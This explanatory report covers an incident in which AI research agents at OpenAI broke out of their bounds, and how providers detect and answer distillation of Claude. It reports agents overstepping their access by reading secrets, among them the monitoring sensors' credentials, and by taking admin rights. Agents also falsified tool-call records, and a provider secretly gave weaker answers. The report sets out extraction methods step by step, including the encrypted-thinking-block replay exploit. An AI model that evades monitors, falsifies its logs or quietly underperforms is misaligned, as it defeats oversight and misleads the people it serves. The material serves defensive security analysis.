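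For several days, neither company knew that the other was investigating the same agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The alert on July 19 concerned OpenAI's internal systems, and nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had separately found the same account and the name of OpenAI's package server. The companies matched their findings nine days after the first data left.

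The agents also did harm during the five and a half hours on July 19. Less than three hours after the alert, they read 956 secrets from an internal store, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

OpenAI says the reasoning its models write out before they act would have been a better record to monitor. A second system can read that reasoning for signs of trouble, and OpenAI says the version it now runs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since METR quotes agents writing excitedly about finding one another. However, OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the incident and gives no false positive rate for it. Alerting the security team also would not necessarily have stopped the agents, given what happened after the alert in June.

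OpenAI also tested its "auto-review" feature on actions from the incident. The feature uses another model to check risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI does not say how many harmless actions the feature would have flagged.

### What METR could reconstruct

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had a copy of 1.2 million entries from the package server, which their software reassembled into about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions.

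To estimate how much was missing, METR picked 100 messages at random and searched its data for the action that created each one. It concluded that its data covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board for July 7 to 13. This estimate is rough because the sample was small. If METR had found 92 of the 100, for example, the true share could plausibly be between 85% and 96%.

The transcripts had start and end times but none for individual actions, so METR estimated the action times and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Without action times, an investigator cannot easily tell which agent had an idea first and which agents copied it.

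In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had also tampered with the record of at least one tool call, so that it showed a different command from the one that ran. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR found no agent that had deleted or edited messages on the board, but could not rule it out. Agents had gained administrator rights over the package server's systems by July 19, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until July 20.

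The team could not read so much text, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR did not notice them lying but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had. The overall counts and the order of the main events are therefore more reliable than the stories about particular agents, many of which METR could not check against the full transcripts.

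### Too many records and too few links

METR says the transcripts are often many millions of tokens long. Even at 2 million tokens each, 1,300 of them would contain about 2 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 65 years to finish.

Companies often keep only a sample of their traces to save money, and how they choose the sample strongly affects whether they keep the evidence of an attack. If the insurer kept each span with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, it would have all three suspicious steps from the email example only 0.1% of the time (0.1³). If it kept or dropped whole traces at the same rate, this would rise to 10%. The insurer would do better still to decide after the task ends, and to keep every trace that contains outside text, an internal file and a new address.

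Some steps never produce a span because a developer forgot to add the logging or an agent bypassed it. As with missing API calls, the insurer can find these gaps by comparing the traces with records the agent does not control, such as the storage log and the network's flow records. The same comparison could expose a falsified tool call, since the real command may leave an entry in those records.

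A complete trace can still leave out who asked for an action. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* observes that OpenTelemetry's fields identify the software that ran, while an auditor also needs to know who authorised it and under what limits. If the claims assistant hands part of a job to a second agent, and that agent calls an outside tool, each of them has to pass on the ID of the original request. If one tool drops the ID, the analyst has no request to compare the action with.

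Shared accounts cause the same problem in the access log. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same credentials for the package server, so a login did not show which agent had logged in. After the July 5 alert, OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new research jobs. At the insurer, 60 handlers might use an assistant that opens every file as `claims-assistant`. An analyst could try to match the storage log to the traces by time. But if the assistant opens 30 files a minute and the two clocks may differ by five seconds either way, each file has about five possible matches.

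The insurer could instead issue a short-lived credential for each task, naming both the handler and the assistant. The storage log would then link the two directly, and an unusual number of files opened for one handler would stand out. Older databases may accept only one account per application. For those, the insurer would have to send the assistant's requests through a gateway that records the handler's name and the task ID before forwarding each request.

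## What an alert is worth and how providers act on it

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 500 are hostile. Its detector catches 90% of the hostile accounts in a week and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

- True alerts: 500 × 0.9 = 450
- False alerts: 999,500 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Precision: 450 / (450 + 1,000) ≈ 31%

More than two thirds of the flagged accounts belong to honest customers, because harmless accounts outnumber hostile ones by about 2,000 to 1. If π is the hostile share of accounts, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then

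precision = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f].

Catching every hostile account would raise precision to only 33%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 82%. A provider therefore usually gains more from removing false alarms than from catching the last few attackers.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this argument to break-ins on ordinary computer networks. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the event is. The paper's example is a small site with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. Even a detector that flagged all 20 of those records would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would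 be real.

Axelsson also worried about how operators respond to false alarms. Studies of control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. No one had run such experiments in computer security, but 69% of the alarms from the detector in the example are false.

### Two signals are better, if they fail separately

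The provider could add a second detector that looks at payment details instead of prompts and has the same error rates. If the two detectors make their mistakes independently, both will flag 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of hostile accounts but only one harmless account in a million.

| When the provider acts | Hostile accounts flagged | Harmless accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector fires | 450 | 1,000 | 31% |
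| Both fire, independent errors | 405 | 1 | 99.8% |
| Both fire, related errors | 405 | 300 | 57% |
| Either fires, independent errors | 495 | 2,000 | 20% |

The third row is more realistic, because one honest activity can set off both detectors. A company that compares models before buying may send the same test questions from several accounts and pay for all of them with one card. The row assumes that the second detector flags 30% of the honest accounts that the first flagged, instead of 0.1%. Missed attacks overlap too, because an operator careful enough to vary the prompts probably also uses separate cards. If the detectors miss many of the same accounts, they also catch more of the same ones, so the number of hostile accounts flagged by both would be above 405, though it cannot exceed 450.

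A provider can measure the overlap by having analysts investigate a random sample of the accounts that both detectors flagged. It should also look for pairs of signals with different innocent explanations. A content alarm and a forged company registration make a good pair, because someone legitimately testing a model might set off the alarm but wouldn't need a false name.

### Sorting the alerts

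At half an hour per alert, the 1,450 alerts from the first detector would keep 18 analysts busy for a week, so software has to do some of the sorting. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage system for catching forbidden requests and answers. A classifier that needs little computing screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more. The first classifier can raise more false alarms because the exchanges it flags are checked again, not refused. An earlier version, which ran one classifier over both sides of every conversation, cut successful attacks by more than half but needed 50% more computing.

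The same arrangement would help with the million accounts. Suppose a first stage flags 95% of the hostile accounts and 2% of the harmless ones, leaving 475 hostile and 19,990 harmless accounts. If a second stage then flags 95% of those hostile accounts and 1% of those harmless ones, analysts receive about 451 true alerts and 200 false ones, for a precision of 69%. But the second stage has to use evidence that the first did not, or it will repeat many of the first stage's mistakes.

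Providers can also wait before acting on an alert. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is expensive when attackers are rare, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies instead. Waiting works better when someone is suspected of copying a model, which takes many answers, than when an administrator key has been stolen. In Sysdig's 2025 case, the intruder gained full control in eight minutes.

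### From a closer look to a ban

How sure a provider should be depends on what it plans to do. Let b be the benefit of acting against a hostile account, c the harm of acting against an honest one, and p the probability that the flagged account is hostile. Acting is worthwhile on average when

p > c / (b + c).

If wrongly banning a customer does 20 times as much harm as a correct ban does good, the provider should ban only when it is more than 20/21 ≈ 95% sure that the ban is correct. If slowing down an honest customer does a tenth as much harm as slowing down a copier does good, the provider needs to be only about 9% sure that the customer is a copier. An alert with a precision of 31% would then justify the slowdown but not the ban. These ratios are invented, and a provider has to estimate its own.

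| Response | Effect on an honest customer | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Little, unless reviewers read private text | A single alert |
| Throttling (a lower speed limit) | Slower service | An alert, plus volume that doesn't fit the account's stated use |
| Identity check | Paperwork and delay | Registration, payment or location details that don't fit together |
| Blocking a request | One missing answer | The content of that request |
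| Ban | Software that depends on the model stops | Several signs with different innocent explanations, and a human check where possible |
| Sharing indicators with other firms | Possible trouble at several companies at once | A confirmed case, and details that belong only to its operator |

An identity check takes an honest company one morning, but someone with 5,000 accounts has to pass it 5,000 times. Purchased identities and shell companies weaken the check, but they also raise the price of each account. Throttling also makes attackers use more accounts. If someone copying a model needs 100,000 answers a day, lowering the daily limit per account from 1,000 answers to 100 forces them to use 1,000 accounts instead of 100.

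Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or about 7,900 a day, for all kinds of violations, not only copying, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Reviewing each account for half an hour would have taken almost 500 people working eight hours every day, so software presumably made most of the decisions, or people made them very quickly. Anthropic can also warn or suspend users before banning them. A ban does little lasting damage to a large campaign because, as Anthropic noted in February, a new account replaces each banned one.

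The NSA, CISA and FBI want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare their records, since a campaign that uses all three may look small to each. They should share rare details, such as a card number that appears only in one campaign, rather than the address of a busy VPN server. A company that receives a warning should not count it as independent confirmation, because two providers that suspect an account because of the same card have only one piece of evidence.

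### Anthropic's defences of October 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on October 12, 2026, reports early evidence that the company's new methods, used together, had cut distillers' data harvest by about 90% to 99%.

The figure mainly concerns Claude's reasoning, the text the model writes before its answer. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that copiers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Copiers value this text highly. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, compared with 71.8% when trained on summaries of the reasoning. Hiding the full reasoning therefore makes the copy worse, but a copier can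 still get a capable model from the summaries.

The reduction is also Anthropic's own estimate, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) stresses. A provider can count only the extraction it recognises. If it recognised all 100 units of extraction before the change, then recognised 5 and missed 20 afterwards, it would report a 95% fall when the real fall was 75%. Nothing published suggests that this happened, but an outsider could not rule it out. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past the full set of defences, and does not know how long the results will last.

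One of those defences is a two-stage classifier that blocks requests for Claude's reasoning. It has caught attempts to have Claude translate its earlier reasoning into another language or write it inside particular tags. Anthropic puts its false positive rate below 0.1%. Neither 许 nor Radar Digital says what that is a percentage of, but it is presumably harmless requests, since the classifier blocks individual requests. If so, the rate cannot be compared directly with the 0.1% of accounts in the earlier example.

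The difference matters for bans. At exactly 0.1%, a customer who sends 1,000 harmless requests a day has a

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of at least one wrongful block that day, if the errors are independent. One block is therefore no reason to close a busy account. Ten in a day would be extremely unlikely by chance, at about 1 in 9 million, but the errors may not be independent. Anthropic warns developers that the offending words can sit in a system prompt (the standing instructions sent with each request) or in the description of a tool. If the insurer's standing instructions asked for Claude's full reasoning, the classifier might block every request the claims software sent. A thousand blocks caused by the same sentence are weaker evidence of bad intent than five blocks on five different wordings, which suggest that somebody is testing the filter.

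Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. 许 reports that some lost access within two hours of starting an attack, while Radar Digital says this happens often. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning also get stricter usage limits.

Attackers now also pay for some failed attempts. In June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal that came before any output was free and did not count towards the account's limits, so an attacker could keep trying new wordings at no charge. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for some of these refusals, including those for reasoning extraction. It puts that safeguard's false positive rate below 0.1%. At $5 per million tokens, a blocked request of 20,000 tokens costs 10 cents, so an attacker who fails 100,000 times pays $10,000. The insurer, with 10,000 harmless requests a day and at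 most 10 wrongful blocks, would pay up to $1 a day, or $1,000 a day if its standing instructions caused every request to be blocked. The charge does not deter somebody using a stolen key, because the key's owner gets the bill.

Anthropic has also given up what it calls meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. Any provider has a financial incentive not to block illicit copiers, because they are paying customers.

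### Defences that do not depend on detection

Some of the reduction must come from a change to how the interface works. When Claude reasons before answering an API request, it returns the reasoning in an encrypted "thinking block". The customer's software cannot read the block, but sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue from where it stopped. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how copiers exploited this:

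1. The copier asks a question and receives an answer with an encrypted block.
2. The copier edits the earlier part of the conversation, for example the instructions or the first question.
3. The copier sends the edited conversation back with the block still in it.
4. Claude decrypts the block to continue the conversation and, because of the edits, prints the reasoning.

The interface now checks that each block comes back with the same messages, instructions and tools that produced it, and returns an error if they differ. A developer can instead have the affected blocks removed, and Claude then answers without them. On some models, only the account that created a block and accounts linked to it can read it, which prevents a banned copier from moving saved conversations to a new account.

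These checks can be applied without identifying who is hostile. The first applies to everyone on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since August 31, 2026 on several earlier models. Anthropic began with new accounts because they had the highest concentration of distillation abuse. Honest developers may also have to rewrite programs that shorten old messages or change the available tools during a conversation. Removing the blocks avoids the error but can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude produces.

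The overall reduction doesn't show how much detection contributed, so the October result alone doesn't prove that log monitoring works. For example, 2% of the extraction would remain if the design changes stopped 80% and the classifier caught 90% of the rest, or if the design changes stopped 90% and the classifier caught 80% of the rest.

### Altering answers in secret

Someone copying a model who gets an error or a ban learns that the provider has noticed. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore recommend that providers who suspect distillation respond covertly, by subtly altering their answers to make them less useful for training. The copier might waste weeks training on the altered answers before finding out.

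Giving worse answers to suspects is risky when many of them are innocent. With the detector from the first example, the provider would do this to 450 hostile accounts and about 1,000 honest ones. An honest customer who receives an error can complain or switch to another model, but if the insurer gets a subtly wrong summary of a claim, it may send the wrong letter without noticing the mistake.

Copiers may also notice spoiled answers before honest customers do. The agencies' advisory says that the Chinese companies have sophisticated methods of checking answer quality to detect countermeasures. If a provider spoils 5% of answers and a copier includes 100 questions that the model normally gets right, the copier has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one spoiled answer. The insurer has less reason to run such a test every day.

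Anthropic tried a related approach in June 2026 and dropped it after an outcry. The documentation for Claude Fable and Mythos had disclosed that the system would identify requests aimed at developing frontier language models and respond less effectively without telling the user. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog post, collects the company's explanations. Anthropic had reasoned that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it, while an invisible one can have a narrower target and very few false positives. It then called this the wrong trade-off, apologised, and said that flagged requests would visibly go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that API customers would get a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

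The June safeguard concerned what people were building, not whether they were copying Claude, so withdrawing it did not settle what to do about suspected distillers. The objection to it also applies to secretly altering suspected distillers' answers, because customers cannot appeal a decision they haven't been told about. Covert alteration would be easier to defend for a group of accounts that an investigation has already tied to false identities. But the provider could then ban those accounts, and the remaining argument for altering answers instead is that a ban prompts the operator to open new ones.

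Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, propose a way to make copying less useful without identifying the copier or spoiling any answer. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce many different answers, and a copier learns more from variety. Their method controls the random choices:

1. The provider sorts each question into a group of questions with similar meaning.
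2. It counts how many times the account has asked a question from that group.
3. It calculates the seed for the random choices from the group, the count and a secret key.

A single account gets a new seed each time, so its answers are as good and as varied as before. If 50 accounts each ask their first question from the same group, they all get the same seed. If they all asked the same maths problem, they would get one solution 50 times instead of up to 50 different ones.

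Diao and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which the model takes no question. If K accounts each collect T answers, the upper limit on the gap between the copy's performance on its training data and on new data normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). With shared seeds, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T, as though the copier had one account. With 50 accounts, the gap could be √50 ≈ 7 times as large. In experiments with pictures, maths problems and programming tasks, models trained on the linked answers did worse than models trained on ordinary ones.

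The method assumes that an honest customer has a single account. If the insurer had a separate account for each department, similar questions from two departments would get matching answers. The method should also be less effective against a copier who covers many subjects, because only similar questions share a seed. It should have no effect on a copier who is patient enough to use one account.

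### An accusation and a 24-hour deadline

KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) describes a post from November 24, 2026, in which an anonymous user of the technology forum Hacker News asked how a company could prove that it was not distilling Claude. According to the post, Anthropic had accused the user's company of collecting Claude's answers to train its own model and had given it 24 hours to show otherwise. The user said the company trained no models and suggested that its regression tests might have caused the alarm. These automated tests repeat a fixed set of questions after every change of settings to check that the answers are still right.

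None of this is verified. The user did not publish Anthropic's message or reply further in the discussion, and Anthropic had not commented publicly by November 26. The explanation is still plausible, because regression tests automatically send many similar requests and save the answers, as someone copying a model would. Another user in the discussion reported that an agent had triggered a "reasoning extraction" flag during harmless work on tax forms. Several commenters suspected a leaked key. In that case, someone else would have used the company's key for the copying without the company's knowledge, and Anthropic's terms make customers responsible for everything done under their account.

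A customer in this position cannot prove that no training run exists anywhere, but it can show what its requests were for. KIberblick recommends using separate keys for production, tests and benchmarks, logging the volume and purpose of each program's requests, and keeping the dated history of the test code. If the code changed at 14:05 and 2,000 test questions followed at 14:06, and this pattern repeated week after week, the tests probably explain the traffic. The customer should also replace its keys at once in case one has leaked.

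A short deadline catches honest customers who can't produce their records in time. If 60% of the honest customers among the 1,450 flagged accounts can produce convincing records within a day, and 5% of the hostile ones can fake them, a one-day deadline would catch 40% of the honest customers.

| Reply within 24 hours | Honest | Hostile | Honest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing records | 600 | 22 | 96% |
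| Nothing convincing | 400 | 428 | 48% |

If a customer doesn't answer, the probability that the account is hostile rises from 31% to only 52%, far short of the 95% that the earlier example required for a ban. An innocent customer may not answer because the message arrived on a Friday evening or because they never kept the records. While it waits for a reply, the provider could lower the account's limits, which would slow someone copying the model without shutting down an honest company's software.

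The notice should also give the customer enough detail to respond. A useful notice would identify the API key, the dates, the volume and a few of the suspicious requests, so that the company could match them with its own logs or discover that somebody else sent them. It can leave out the detection rule, which the customer does not need and which would help real copiers avoid detection. Someone who did not make the original decision should review any appeal. The provider should also record the outcome, because it may use its records to train later detectors, and those records would otherwise still label a cleared account as hostile.

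A provider can close an account on weaker evidence than a court would require. A LawAI commentary argues that distillation, as AI companies describe it, is very unlikely to support a successful trade secret claim under current law. It also argues that counting every breach of a provider's terms as theft would leave no limit on what counts as theft. The more serious legal question is whether the copier used false identities, misrepresented credentials or got around access limits in other ways. A log of similar-looking requests does not show this, so a provider that intends to sue also has to preserve sign-up, payment and access records.
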